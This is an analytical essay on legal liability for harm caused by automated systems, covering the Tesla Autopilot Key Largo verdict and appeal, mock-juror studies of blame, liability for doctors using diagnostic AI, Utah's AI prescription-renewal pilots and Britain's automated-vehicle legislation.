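McGee's Tesla checked for hands on the wheel by sensing pressure on it. If he ignored several warnings, it switched Autopilot off for the rest of the drive, which Tesla called a strikeout. Tesla's records showed that he had 23 strikeouts in the three months he owned the car. He often got around them by shifting into park and then back into drive, which the car treated as a new drive. On the evening of the crash he had already had one strikeout and was one warning away from another.

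### Which theories reached the jury

Benavides Leon's estate and Angulo sued Tesla, and Tesla asked for summary judgment, a ruling before trial that no reasonable jury could find for the other side. In June 2025 Judge Beth Bloom granted it on the claims of defective manufacture and negligent misrepresentation, but she let the jury decide whether Tesla had designed Autopilot defectively and failed to warn drivers adequately.

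Marquette University Law School's *Tesla to Face Jury Trial over Autopilot Defects* identifies two main design defects that a jury could reasonably find under the judge's ruling. The first was that drivers could use Autopilot on roads it could not handle. The owner's manual limited automatic steering to motorways and similar roads, but nothing stopped McGee from using it on Card Sound Road. The second was that the car did too little to make sure drivers were watching the road.

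Florida law has two tests for a defective design: whether the product was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, and whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the danger. For the second test, the victims could cite Cadillac's Super Cruise, which already worked only on roads the company had approved. Tesla answered that its design met the state of the art and the industry guidance of 2019, under which the driver alone decided where to use a Level 2 system.

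On the harder question of causation, Alan Moore, an expert for the victims, testified that a one-week lockout after repeated strikeouts would have prevented the crash. Tesla objected that nobody could know whether a lockout would have been in force that evening, and that Moore's only evidence of how lockouts change drivers' behaviour was undocumented conversations with Tesla owners. Judge Bloom admitted the opinion and let the jury decide how much weight to give it.

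Moore's opinion was stronger than its sources. McGee averaged one strikeout every four days, so a week's lockout would have either kept him off Autopilot for much of the three months or made him more careful. But the opinion could not establish that he would have driven better by hand. Moore conceded that people drop their phones in ordinary cars and that other drivers had run the same stop sign without Autopilot. The victims had to prove only that the defect had contributed substantially to the crash, not that the crash would have been impossible without it.

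The argument that the car should have braked was weaker. Tesla said it had designed the emergency braking for vehicles ahead in the same lane, not for the side of a parked one, and Moore never firmly said that the brakes should have come on. The parties also disputed whether McGee had disabled braking by pressing the accelerator. Bloom let the jury hear about Tesla's night-time crash tests, although its expert had switched off driver assistance in the test cars.

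### The data Tesla said it did not have

Both sides had an interest in what the car had detected, but for years the victims could not find out. The Washington Post reported in August 2025 that the car had sent a record of the crash to Tesla's servers within minutes and then deleted its own copy. Tesla told the victims' lawyers that it did not have the record. The lawyers hired an independent researcher, known online as greentheonly, who examined a copy of the memory from the car's Autopilot computer. He found traces of the deleted record and evidence that Tesla had received it. Tesla then found the record on its servers, and its lawyers called the earlier failure to produce it an honest mistake.

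Bloom did not accept that explanation. In October 2025, after the trial, she sanctioned Tesla for violations she called "willful" and "deliberate", according to *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla's $243M Autopilot crash verdict* in Electrek, a trade publication openly critical of Tesla's marketing of driver assistance. Tesla had already asked for a new trial, arguing that evidence about the data had unfairly prejudiced the jury (Tesla, 2025).

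Moore used the recovered video, overlaid with what the software had detected, to testify that the car had registered the stop sign, the Tahoe and Angulo in time for a warning to help. Without this record, the two sides would have argued about what the car's sensors could have seen, with the burden of proof on the victims. German and UN rules require cars to record who was driving, but they would not have required this car to keep what its cameras had detected. The Florida victims got that evidence because they could pay for a specialist and the deletion was incomplete.

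### What Tesla had told the public

The jury also heard what Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had said about the technology. Tesla claimed in a 2016 commercial that the person in the driver's seat "is only there for legal reasons". Musk said radar gave the cars "superhuman sensors". Two days before the crash, he predicted that within about a year "having a human intervene will decrease safety", and compared the driver to a lift operator.

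There was no evidence that McGee had seen the commercial or heard Musk, and he said Musk's claims had not influenced his purchase, so the commercial and the claims are weak evidence of why he reached for his phone. They were more relevant to what an ordinary consumer would expect of the car, which does not depend on what one owner had heard, and to whether Tesla had encouraged the misuse it warned against in its manual. In a survey that Tesla commissioned in Germany, 47 of 675 drivers (7%) thought the car could drive itself. Although Tesla could call that a small minority, the same share of a fleet of hundreds of thousands of cars would be many drivers.

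Two federal agencies also criticised the design. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety, found that Autopilot combined weak checks on the driver with a degree of control that encouraged confidence, and that its name was misleading. NHTSA reached these conclusions after the crash, so they are little evidence of what Tesla knew when it sold the car. The NTSB's 2017 recommendations are better evidence, because they described both defects two years before McGee's crash. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida records that Tesla did not respond to them.

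### The verdict and the arithmetic

On 1 August 2025 the jury put 67% of the responsibility on McGee and 33% on Tesla. It valued the compensation at $129 million, of which $59 million was for Benavides Leon's death and $70 million for Angulo. Florida makes each party pay only its own share, so Tesla owes 33% of each sum:

- for Benavides Leon's death, 33% of $59 million, or $19.47 million, usually rounded to $19.5 million
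- for Angulo, 33% of $70 million, or $23.1 million

Together these come to $42.57 million. The jury added $200 million in punitive damages, which are meant to punish the defendant rather than compensate the victim, bringing the total to about $243 million. McGee had settled separately for an undisclosed sum.

Florida normally caps punitive damages at three times compensatory damages, but the two sides disagree about which figure to multiply. Tesla wants its own share, and the victims want the full $129 million. The possible results are far apart:

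| Punitive damages | Compensatory | Punitive | Tesla pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the jury awarded; three times $129 million is $387 million, so the cap has no effect | $42.57m | $200m | $242.57m |
| Capped at three times Tesla's share | $42.57m | $127.71m | $170.28m |
| Equal to Tesla's share | $42.57m | $42.57m | $85.14m |
| None | $42.57m | $0 | $42.57m |

Using Tesla's share would save the company $72.29 million. Tesla also asked Bloom to cut total compensation from $129 million to at most $69 million, which would reduce its 33% share to $22.77 million.

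### The appeal

Bloom refused to overturn the verdict in February 2026, writing that the evidence "more than supports" it, Insurance Journal reported. Tesla appealed to the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court in Atlanta that had ordered fault to be reconsidered in the Cali case.

Tesla argues that McGee's recklessness was the only cause and that the car had no defect. Several groups support Tesla. The *Brief of the Chamber of Commerce of the United States of America* (2026) argues that no car on sale in 2019 would have prevented the crash, and that Tesla could have limited its liability by leaving out driver assistance. In August, a manufacturers' trade association added that the verdict would punish carmakers for failing to prevent reckless driving (Kang, 2026, *Biz Group Urges 11th Circ. To Toss $243M Tesla Crash Verdict*). The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia want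 the court to enter judgment for Tesla or order a new trial or, failing that, to limit punitive damages to three times Tesla's share of the compensation.

The victims answered in September that the jury had heard enough evidence to find that Tesla had misled McGee about Autopilot's safety and that defects had led to the crash (Curley, 2026, *Family Tells 11th Circ. Tesla Can't Undo $243M Crash Verdict*). The court still had not ruled in November, when Tesla again urged it to vacate the verdict (Curley, 2026).

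The victims have the better argument on liability. A manufacturer must guard against foreseeable carelessness, and Tesla had foreseen McGee's, since its own software had logged it 23 times. The Chamber has a fair point that liability gives companies an incentive to leave the technology out, but it takes the point too far. A feature that lets people stop steering for long periods gives them a reason to look away that a plain car does not. The Chamber also objects that geofencing, which restricts a system to approved places, was not the industry's custom. The victims did not have to show that it was, because the test was whether a reasonable alternative existed.

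Tesla's case is stronger on punitive damages. Florida requires clear and convincing evidence of intentional misconduct or gross negligence, and its courts compare the required degree of fault to that for manslaughter. Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-enterprise law group that filed in support of Tesla, argues that such damages are inappropriate when the maker met industry standards and took steps to reduce the risk, and someone else was mainly to blame. It relies on *Tesla v. Banner*, a February 2025 ruling on the death of another Autopilot user, Jeremy Banner. Judge Kuntz (2025), writing for a Florida appeals court, refused to let Banner's estate claim punitive damages because it had not shown the required level of negligence. Federal courts normally have to follow such rulings on state law.

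Bloom distinguished *Banner* because it concerned whether the estate could add a claim, whereas she had a full trial record. Tesla's supporters reply that the estate had finished gathering evidence by then. The facts about the drivers may distinguish the cases better. Banner had switched Autopilot on only about ten seconds before he died, so Tesla had no warning about him from his car, while McGee's car had recorded months of misuse. It is hard to predict whether the judges in Atlanta will consider that difference enough.

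If the punitive award survives, Tesla will probably have the stronger argument about the cap. In *Coates v. R.J. Reynolds Tobacco* (2023), the Florida Supreme Court compared a $16 million punitive award with the $150,000 the defendant owed after apportionment, not the $300,000 the jury had found in total. The court was deciding whether the award was excessive, which is a slightly different question from which figure the cap multiplies. But the victims' reading has an odd result. In the Chamber's example, a defendant who is 1% responsible for a $1 million loss would owe $10,000 in compensation and could owe $3 million in punitive damages.

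Tesla also argues that the US Constitution allows no more than one dollar of punitive damages for each dollar of compensation here. The Supreme Court has suggested that ratio as a guide, not a fixed limit, when compensation is already large. The Chamber adds that the award far exceeds the federal civil penalty for safety violations, which is $21,000 per vehicle. But penalties for a related series of violations can reach $105 million, and the $200 million award is less than twice that.

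According to Electrek's *Tesla has to pay historical $243 million judgement over Autopilot crash* (2026), Tesla also claims that a pre-trial agreement limits punitive damages to three times compensatory damages. That limit would not by itself settle which compensatory figure to use. For later cases, a Florida Senate bill would have limited the liability of companies that make advanced driving systems and restricted punitive damages against them, but it died in committee in March 2026.

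### Trials Tesla won, and cases it settled

Before the Miami verdict, Tesla had done well with juries. In April 2023 a jury in Los Angeles found it not liable to Justine Hsu, whose car had swerved into a kerb while on Autopilot. In October 2023 a jury in Riverside, California, rejected a claim over the death of Micah Lee, whose car had left the road and hit a tree. Lee had been drinking, and the two sides disputed whether Autopilot was on.

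Both cases involved harm to a Tesla's own driver or passengers. Benavides Leon and Angulo were bystanders, so jurors could not hold them to on-screen warnings as they can a driver who accepted them. The Riverside case also centred on an alleged manufacturing fault, while the Miami jury considered logs, federal recommendations and the dispute over the missing data. Three verdicts are too few to show which of these differences mattered.

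Tesla settled with Walter Huang's family in 2024, just before trial. Huang died in 2018 when his car hit a motorway barrier while he was playing a game on his phone. Jalopnik's *Tesla Must Pay $243 Million Judgement Over Fatal 2019 Autopilot Crash* reports that Tesla has settled at least four more Autopilot suits since the Miami verdict, a number it takes from Electrek. Settlements remove the risk of another punitive award, but they also keep the evidence out of open court and leave other judges few rulings to follow.

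### The moral crumple zone

Madeleine Clare Elish called the pattern she and Hwang had described in their 2015 history of autopilot and cruise control a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish argued that the nearest human in a complex automated system can similarly take the blame for a failure over which she had little control, which protects the technology and its makers. Her main examples were the Three Mile Island nuclear accident of 1979 and Air France 447.

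The claim has two parts, that the person takes most of the blame and that she had too little control to deserve it. The crashes of this period support the first part unevenly:

| Crash | The person at the wheel | The company |
|---|---|---|
| Tempe, 2018 | Pleaded guilty to endangerment; three years' probation | Settled with family members; no charges |
| Key Largo, 2019 | 67% of the responsibility; settled | 33% of the responsibility; about $243 million, under appeal |
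| Gardena, California, 2019: a Tesla on Autopilot ran a red light and killed two people | Pleaded no contest to manslaughter; two years' probation | No charges |
| San Francisco, 2023: a driverless Cruise taxi dragged a pedestrian whom another car had knocked into its path | Nobody in the car | $500,000 criminal fine for a false report to the regulator |

Only drivers and operators received criminal penalties for the deaths, while companies paid most of the known compensation. Cruise, which had no operator to blame, was punished for misleading a regulator rather than for the injury, much as Boeing was after the 737 MAX crashes. Elish's theory therefore describes American criminal cases better than civil ones. The theory also failed for one of her own examples when the Paris court of appeal held Airbus and Air France responsible and said the pilots could not be reproached.

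The second part fits less well. McGee had 11 seconds of clear road and had pressed the accelerator himself. Vasquez could have stopped the car if she had been looking. Neither was as powerless as the Lion Air crew, who had never heard of the software pushing their aircraft's nose down. But Vasquez's employer and McGee's carmaker had good reason to expect that people in their position would stop watching, so it is unfair to treat their lapses as the whole explanation.

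Court cases also reflect a selection effect. When a system fails and an attentive person catches the mistake, there is usually no crash and so no trial. The cases that reach court are mostly those in which the person also failed, however poor the system is. This makes it easy to conclude that human carelessness is the problem, even if better driver monitoring would have prevented many of the crashes.

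### How people divide blame

Experiments can vary who made the mistake while keeping everything else the same. Edmond Awad and colleagues (2020), in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*, described a car that kills a pedestrian while two drivers share control. One is in charge and the other can step in. Each could be a human or a machine, which gives four combinations, and the researchers wrote two kinds of accident for each:

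1. Bad intervention. The driver in charge is on a safe course, and the second driver takes over and steers into the pedestrian. Only the second driver makes a mistake.
2. Missed intervention. The driver in charge is heading for the pedestrian, and the second driver fails to step in. Both make a mistake.

Participants rated how much each party was to blame. When only one driver had made a mistake, that driver got more of the blame, whether human or machine. When both had made mistakes, as in the Tempe and Key Largo crashes, participants blamed the machine less. Awad and colleagues concluded that juries might not hold manufacturers responsible enough and that federal rules might have to set the standards for cars with shared control.

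Later experiments complicate this. Matija Franklin, Awad and David Lagnado (2021) compared automated cars with human drivers who made mistakes in easy and difficult situations. People took the difficulty into account but blamed the automated cars more in both. Peng Liu and Yong Du (2022) found that people judged a crash caused by the automation more harshly than an identical crash caused by the human sharing control, and thought the victim deserved more compensation. People may blame a machine more when the mistake is clearly its own and less when a human should have stepped in, which would reconcile the results. If so, a company that keeps a person in the driving seat gains some protection from blame even if that person adds little safety.

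Niek Beckers and colleagues (2022) tested whether people blame drivers less when automation reduces their ability to avoid a crash. Participants recognised that a driver using partial automation was less able to avoid the crash, but still blamed the driver most. This is the closest experimental support for Elish's argument because it distinguishes how much control drivers had from how much blame they received.

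Participants in these experiments read a short description, judged alone and usually rated each party on a separate scale, whereas jurors hear weeks of evidence, argue with each other and have to divide 100% of the responsibility between the parties. The Miami jurors assigned 67% to McGee, in line with what Awad and Beckers found. They also awarded $200 million against Tesla, contrary to what Awad and colleagues had feared. The most likely reasons are details that a short description leaves out, such as the strikeout log, Musk's promises and the data that Tesla had said it did not have. Mary Cummings, an expert witness, also told the court that drivers who use Autopilot grow complacent and take more risks, but the jurors still held McGee twice as responsible as Tesla.

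## Doctors, diagnostic software and liability, 2018–2026

A doctor who uses diagnostic software is usually in much the same legal position as McGee was in his Tesla, because the software assists her but she is responsible for the decision. Since 2018 a few companies have tried a different arrangement, in which the software makes the diagnosis without a doctor and its maker is responsible for errors.

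### Software that advises and software that decides

Most medical software gives advice. A program might mark a suspicious spot on a chest X-ray, and a radiologist accepts or dismisses the finding. Most legal experts consider the radiologist responsible for the final decision, according to the 2026 review *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*.

In April 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised IDx-DR, a test for diabetic retinopathy that doesn't need a specialist to interpret the images. The disease damages the retina and can cause blindness. Staff at an ordinary doctor's practice photograph the patient's eyes, and the software recommends either referral to an eye specialist or another test in a year. In a trial with 900 patients, it correctly identified 87.4% of those with more than mild disease and 89.5% of those with mild or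 no disease.

Michael Abràmoff, the eye specialist who founded the company behind the test, said that the company accepted liability for the software's errors and carried malpractice insurance, as doctors do. *Ethical and practical challenges of generative AI in healthcare and proposed solutions* summarises the condition he and his co-authors set, which is that the developer is at fault only if the clinic used the software properly and carefully. A clinician who used it merely as an aid is at fault herself. A practice therefore still has to take usable photographs, test only suitable patients and act on a referral.

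A maker that accepts liability for errors does not necessarily have to pay for every wrong result. The test misses about one in eight patients with the disease, and the FDA knew this when it authorised the test. Under ordinary negligence or product liability rules, a patient whose disease the software missed would have to show more than the miss itself. She could still sue the practice, although the maker's promise may determine whether the maker or the practice finally pays.

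The American Medical Association (AMA), the largest association of US doctors, says in its policy summary (AMA, 2019) that developers of autonomous systems are in the best position to manage liability for system failure or misdiagnosis and "must accept this liability", including by keeping suitable insurance. If a hospital or insurer makes doctors use a system and this prevents them from reducing the risk, the policy assigns all applicable liability to whoever issued the mandate. For doctors' own use of AI, the AMA wants liability to be limited and to follow existing malpractice law. The AMA represents doctors, who would benefit from these rules, but its main argument is sound for autonomous systems, because the maker can test the software on thousands of images, while a family doctor using it may be unable to judge even one.

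State medical boards, which license and discipline doctors, focus on the doctor. In April 2024, their federation, the FSMB, adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*. Doctors are accountable for how they use AI and for the outcomes, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Federation of State Medical Boards Outlines Guidelines for Physician's Use of AI* (2024). They are accountable even when the hospital supplied the software, as Payne (2024) reported in *Medical Board Group Keeps AI Liability Focus On Doctors*.

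The boards decide who keeps a licence and the AMA is mostly discussing who pays, so the two positions conflict less than they seem to. But if a hospital required an emergency doctor to use a tool and it made an error, her professional association would blame the hospital and her licensing board would blame her. The boards' guidance also assumes a doctor stands between the software and the patient. In 2026 the FSMB set up a workgroup to draft guidelines for tools that work with little or no direct supervision by a doctor.

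### Following and overriding the software

A doctor who receives advice can follow it or override it, and the advice can turn out to be right or wrong. Negligence law asks something different in each of the four cases:

| | The software was right | The software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **She followed it** | Usually nothing, because nobody made a mistake. If the treatment harmed the patient anyway, was it a reasonable treatment with the proper precautions? | Would a reasonable doctor have accepted this advice, given what she could see at the time? |
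| **She overrode it** | Did she have a good reason, and would following the advice have prevented the harm? | Usually nothing, because she caught the error. If the patient was harmed, was the treatment she chose instead reasonable? |

Most lawsuits will come from cases in which the doctor accepted an incorrect software result or rejected a correct one. She could not know whether the result was correct when she decided, so the court has to judge her by the information she had. Whether the software was correct matters more for causation. If a radiologist dismisses a marked spot that turns out to be cancer, the patient has a dated record showing that the software had flagged it on the radiologist's screen.

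When software gives a doctor wrong advice, her best defence is usually that the advice matched standard care. In 2019 the legal scholars Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and Glenn Cohen argued that this gives doctors a reason to avoid unusual recommendations. A doctor who follows one and harms the patient has departed from the usual treatment on a computer's advice, whereas the law tends to protect a doctor who gives the usual treatment, even if the patient does badly and the computer was right. A cautious doctor would then use the software only to confirm what she already intended to do, and patients would lose most of the benefit of personalised advice.

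Following usual practice may come to protect doctors less. The 2026 review on autonomous AI notes that courts could find a doctor negligent for ignoring a tool once it is accurate and common enough. Doctors interviewed for *Physician Perspectives on the Potential Benefits and Risks of Applying Artificial Intelligence*, a study of psychiatric medicine, expected to be blamed for trusting a flawed recommendation and also feared the legal risk of departing from the software's advice.

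### What mock jurors decided

*When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) tested Price and his colleagues' prediction on potential jurors. The researchers surveyed 2,060 American adults online in March 2020 about a woman with ovarian cancer, and analysed the answers of 1,356. The hospital's software recommended either the standard dose of a chemotherapy drug, 900 mg every three weeks, or a non-standard 4,500 mg. The doctor either followed the advice or gave the other dose, and the patient was harmed in every version. Participants rated, on a scale from 1 to 7, whether a reasonable doctor could have made the same decision.

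A larger team including the same three researchers repeated the experiment in 2023 and 2024, as Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) report in *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*. They added German adults and German doctors, because German courts appoint independent medical experts whose opinions often decide a case. Higher ratings mean less risk of liability:

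| What the doctor did | US adults, 2020 (1,356) | US adults, 2023 (1,202) | German adults (1,358) | German doctors (248) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted standard advice | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Accepted non-standard advice | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Rejected non-standard advice and gave the standard dose | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Rejected standard advice and gave the non-standard dose | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

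(The 2026 article prints the German doctors' second figure as 60.07, an evident misprint for 6.07.)

Because the patient was always harmed, the software's advice was wrong whenever the doctor followed it and right whenever she rejected it. The Americans surveyed in 2020 were thus more lenient towards doctors who followed bad advice than towards those who overrode good advice. They even rated a doctor who gave five times the usual dose on the software's recommendation as slightly more reasonable than one who rejected that recommendation and gave the usual dose. Price and his colleagues had predicted the opposite.

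By 2023 that last difference had disappeared, and the gap between the best and worst decisions had shrunk from 1.90 points to 0.71. Tacconelli and colleagues call the earlier result robust. The order did hold among Americans, but the gap was so much smaller that a doctor should not count on much protection from agreeing with a machine. Accepting or rejecting non-standard advice made no significant difference in any of the three later groups.

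In a 2025 study led by Michael Bernstein and Grayson Baird at Brown University, 1,334 American participants read about a radiologist who had missed a brain bleed or a lung cancer. In some versions the radiologist used no software, in others the software also missed the abnormality, and in the rest the software flagged it. When the software had flagged the abnormality, 72.9% of participants found against the radiologist, according to AZmed, a company that sells software for reading X-rays. Participants were less likely to do so when the software had also missed it. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) quotes Bernstein as saying that when radiologists miss something the software correctly found, it "could be worse for them" than if they had used no software.

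AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* reported that participants judged the radiologist less severely when they learned the software's error rates. This is reasonable, because if 95 of every 100 marks are false alarms, a radiologist has to dismiss most of them to do the job. A hospital that never measures its software's error rates deprives its doctors of this defence.

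In *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, the same team then asked 282 participants to judge a radiologist who reached the same wrong conclusion after reviewing a scan either once or twice. Nearly 75% thought the radiologist had failed in the duty of care after one review, compared with 53% after two. The experiment did not explore why, according to Penn State. Perhaps participants took the second review as a sign of independent judgement.

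Together, the experiments suggest that a doctor is legally safer agreeing with the software, particularly when it recommends ordinary care. That is a poor incentive, because hospitals keep a doctor in the process to catch the software's mistakes.

Real verdicts might not match these ratings, partly for the same reasons as in the experiments on blame for car crashes. Malpractice jurors would hear medical experts from both sides, but the short cases included no expert testimony. An average rating of 4.74 also cannot be converted into a chance of losing a trial. The chemotherapy cases assumed that the doctor's decision had caused the harm, which is often the main dispute in a cancer case because the patient might have died anyway. Tobia and colleagues excluded 693 people who failed comprehension checks, which a court cannot do with jurors, but including them did not change the results. Most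 malpractice claims settle before a jury hears them, and there are still too few real cases about medical AI to compare with the experiments.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah has gone further than the 2018 eye test by letting software authorise medicines. Its Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can suspend particular state rules for a company for a limited time. In October 2025 it signed a twelve-month agreement with Doctronic, a company whose software renews existing prescriptions. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) describes the process:

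1. The patient proves her identity and photographs the label or bottle of her medicine.
2. The software checks Surescripts, a national prescription network, for a more recent prescription.
3. It asks whether the medicine is working and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent changes in her health.
4. It approves a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days, or passes the case to a doctor. It cannot start a treatment, change a dose or renew a controlled substance.

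State and federal laws technically do not allow software to refill prescriptions. Utah waived the requirements, and the FDA signalled that it did not plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press article *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026).

Doctors review the software's work in three phases. Utah has since approved similar pilots, including one in which Legion Health renews psychiatric medicines and one, announced in October 2026, in which Nolla Health's software examines photographs of a patient's face and issues first-time prescriptions for acne. The last is described in Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). Their review rules differ:

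| | Doctronic | Legion Health | Nolla Health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors check before the pharmacy receives the prescription | First 250 patients | First 250 requests | Every prescription in the first phase, by two doctors |
| Doctors check afterwards | Next 1,000 patients | Next 1,000 requests | Every prescription in the second phase |
| Final phase | 5–10% each month | Random monthly sample | At least 10% |
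| Agreement with doctors needed to advance | No figure in the 2025 agreement | Over 98%, then over 99% | At least 95%, and no missed case that required a doctor |

The office later tightened Doctronic's first phase, so that each group of medicines needs 250 prescriptions of its own before it can advance.

A sample of 250 renewals is small for finding rare dangers. If doctors found no dangerous renewal among them, the true rate could still be as high as about 1.2% at the 95% confidence level.

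In Doctronic's early results, the software recommended renewing the prescription in 72% of cases, and reviewing doctors agreed with 91% of those recommendations, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), a Hungarian news report. Doctors thought the software was too cautious in 31% of the cases where it did not recommend renewal. At these rates, doctors would disagree with about 65 renewals per 1,000 requests. If the rates were the same in the final phase, a 5–10% sample would include between three and seven of those 65, and patients would already have received the medicines.

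In its first status report, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the office said that the disagreements carried at most minor-to-moderate risk and that it knew of no serious safety incident. But doctors' agreement with the software is an imperfect measure of safety, because the 2025 regulatory agreement does not require them to reach their own decision before seeing the software's, and the mock-juror studies suggest that agreeing is legally safer for them.

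In April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) explains that the state refused because a doctor was still approving every renewal. That reason was sound for the first phase but gives little support for the third. The office now consults a working group from the board, and third-party evaluators will help oversee the expanded programme, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026).

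### Who pays, and what the records show

Utah waived only its own enforcement. A harmed patient can still sue, and Doctronic must protect the state offices that signed the agreement from claims arising out of its work. According to the office's *Frequently Asked Questions*, companies must carry malpractice insurance that covers AI or insure themselves, and may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm in their terms of use. Doctronic's 2025 agreement required adequate "financial resources" but did not mention insurance. Company officials told Medical Economics (2026) that Doctronic had bought a malpractice policy that explicitly covers its software. Self-insurance is the weak point in the rule because it protects a patient only while the company can pay.

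Every prescription also carries the name of a licensed doctor. The office presents this as a guarantee that someone is accountable for each order, and says that the licensing standards for these doctors are unchanged. However, the 2025 agreement suspends state discipline against a doctor whose only role is to be the named prescriber and who has no direct contact with the patient. She can still be sued, and in the later phases the lawsuit could be over a prescription that no doctor had seen before the pharmacy received it. Elish's moral crumple zone describes her position better than it describes McGee's, since he had the road in front of him. An agreement that required the company to pay any judgment against her would be fairer.

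Doctronic agreed to log every decision point in the software and keep the log available for review. Each month it reports how many renewals the software approved and refused, how often doctors agreed, and any complaints. It must also report harm from a renewal, but only harm "of which Participant becomes aware". A patient who goes to hospital with a bad reaction may never tell the company, so a month without reported harm is weak evidence that nobody was harmed.

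The agreement also exempts the software from the requirement that telehealth providers keep medical records and make them available to patients. It does not specify how long Doctronic must keep its log, and it gives patients no express right to see it. A patient who sued Doctronic would need to know what she had told the software and why it approved the renewal, but the company might hold the only full record.

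## Laws that move liability from the user to the company, 2018–2026

Utah let software renew prescriptions but left liability for any resulting harm to existing law. Legislators have gone further with cars. Britain passed Acts in 2018 and 2024 that remove most of the liability for a self-driving car's behaviour from the person in the driving seat. Germany and California have made companies or vehicle owners responsible for driverless cars, and China has drafted a rule that would make carmakers responsible for some cars that still have a driver.

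### Britain's insurers pay first

Part 1 of the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 has been in force since April 2021. If an insured car on a government list causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate anyone who is hurt, including the person in the driving seat. Victims don't have to prove that anyone was careless. The insurer can then reclaim the money from whoever else would have been liable to the victim, such as the maker.

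Suppose a car driving itself hits a cyclist who has no lights, and her losses come to £600,000. If a court puts a quarter of the responsibility on the cyclist, the insurer pays her £450,000. The insurer can then sue the maker, but only on grounds that the cyclist could have used herself, so it has to prove negligence or a defect. If it cannot prove either, it bears the loss and passes it on through premiums. Under the Act, the difficult technical dispute with the maker therefore falls to the insurer instead of the cyclist. The insurer can afford engineers and will see many similar crashes.

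The owner of the car keeps some risk. An insurer can refuse to compensate her for an accident that resulted directly from software changes her policy prohibits, or from her failure to install an update she should have known was critical to safety. It must still pay injured third parties, but it can reclaim that money from her as far as the policy allows. She also gets nothing for her own injuries if the accident was wholly due to her negligence in letting the car drive itself when it was not appropriate to do so. The Act does not define "appropriate", so a court would have to decide, for example, whether she should have let the car drive itself in thick fog.

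Under the 2018 wording, a car is driving itself only if no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. After a crash, a court may therefore have to decide whether the car needed monitoring. Under the 2024 Act's amendments, a car will instead count as driving itself whenever it is travelling with an authorised feature switched on, which is much easier to prove from a log.

### What the company takes on

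The *Automated Vehicles Act 2024* adds criminal law and regulation to the insurance scheme. It became law in May 2024, but the government does not expect it to be fully in force until the second half of 2027, according to the Department for Transport's *Automated Passenger Services permitting scheme Government Response* (2026). Ministers have yet to make the regulations that will settle much of the detail, including how long a driver will have to take over.

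The reasoning behind the Act came from a four-year review by the law commissions of England and Wales and of Scotland. According to the Scottish Law Commission, a person using driver assistance remains fully responsible for the driving, however advanced the assistance, but may relax and turn their attention elsewhere once a feature counts as self-driving. The 2024 Act therefore lets the government authorise a car only if it can travel safely and legally without anyone monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. The Act's safety principles must aim for a standard at least as high as that of careful and competent human drivers.

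Each authorised car must have an "authorised self-driving entity", which is normally expected to be the maker or the software developer. This company has general responsibility for keeping the car fit to drive itself, and it needs a good reputation and enough money to do so. If the car travels with nobody in a position to take control, a licensed operator must also detect and respond to problems on the journey.

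When the car breaks a traffic rule, no one in it commits an offence. The official *Commentary on provisions of Act* (2024) explains that the car has committed a "traffic infraction" if it does something that would be an offence, or would lead to a penalty charge, if a person did it. The government can then order the company to change its software, compensate road users for loss or inconvenience, or pay a penalty. Regulations will set the maximum penalty and may tie it to turnover.

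The Act allows prison sentences only for dishonesty or secrecy about safety and for using vehicles in ways it does not allow. A company commits an offence if it gives the government false or misleading safety information, or fails to provide safety information when required. It has a defence if it proves that it took all reasonable precautions. The maximum sentence for an individual is five years, or 14 if the concealed risk leads to a death or serious injury. Managers who consented to the offence are also liable. The company may have to name one person who is held responsible for the information unless that person proves they were diligent.

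This offence goes further than the American case against Boeing, where prosecutors relied on deceit, because a British company could be guilty of misleading the regulator through carelessness. It is narrower than the French judgment against Airbus, because a company that reported a risk honestly and then handled it badly would not commit it. Prosecutors could still use the general law of corporate manslaughter, which requires a gross breach of duty.

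The Act also protects people whom investigators compel to answer questions. Prosecutors generally cannot use their answers against them, except in cases about false or withheld information. This is close to the protection that controllers' associations wanted after the Japanese convictions, but it does not cover the car's data.

### What the user still answers for

The Act calls the person who could take control of such a car, but is not controlling it, the user-in-charge. She commits no offence because of the way the car drives. If the car causes harm just before she takes over, she remains protected unless her own driving afterwards falls below that of a careful and competent driver. The protection has limits:

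- **Her own condition.** The immunity covers the manner of driving and not the driver's fitness or qualifications. A user-in-charge who is drunk or has no licence can therefore still face prosecution.
- **A missed takeover request.** When the car asks her to take control, a period begins in which she must do so. She loses the immunity when that period ends.
- **A car in an obviously dangerous state.** She commits an offence if a careful user would have seen, when switching the feature on, that the car was too dangerous to use. The maximum is two years in prison, or life if somebody dies.
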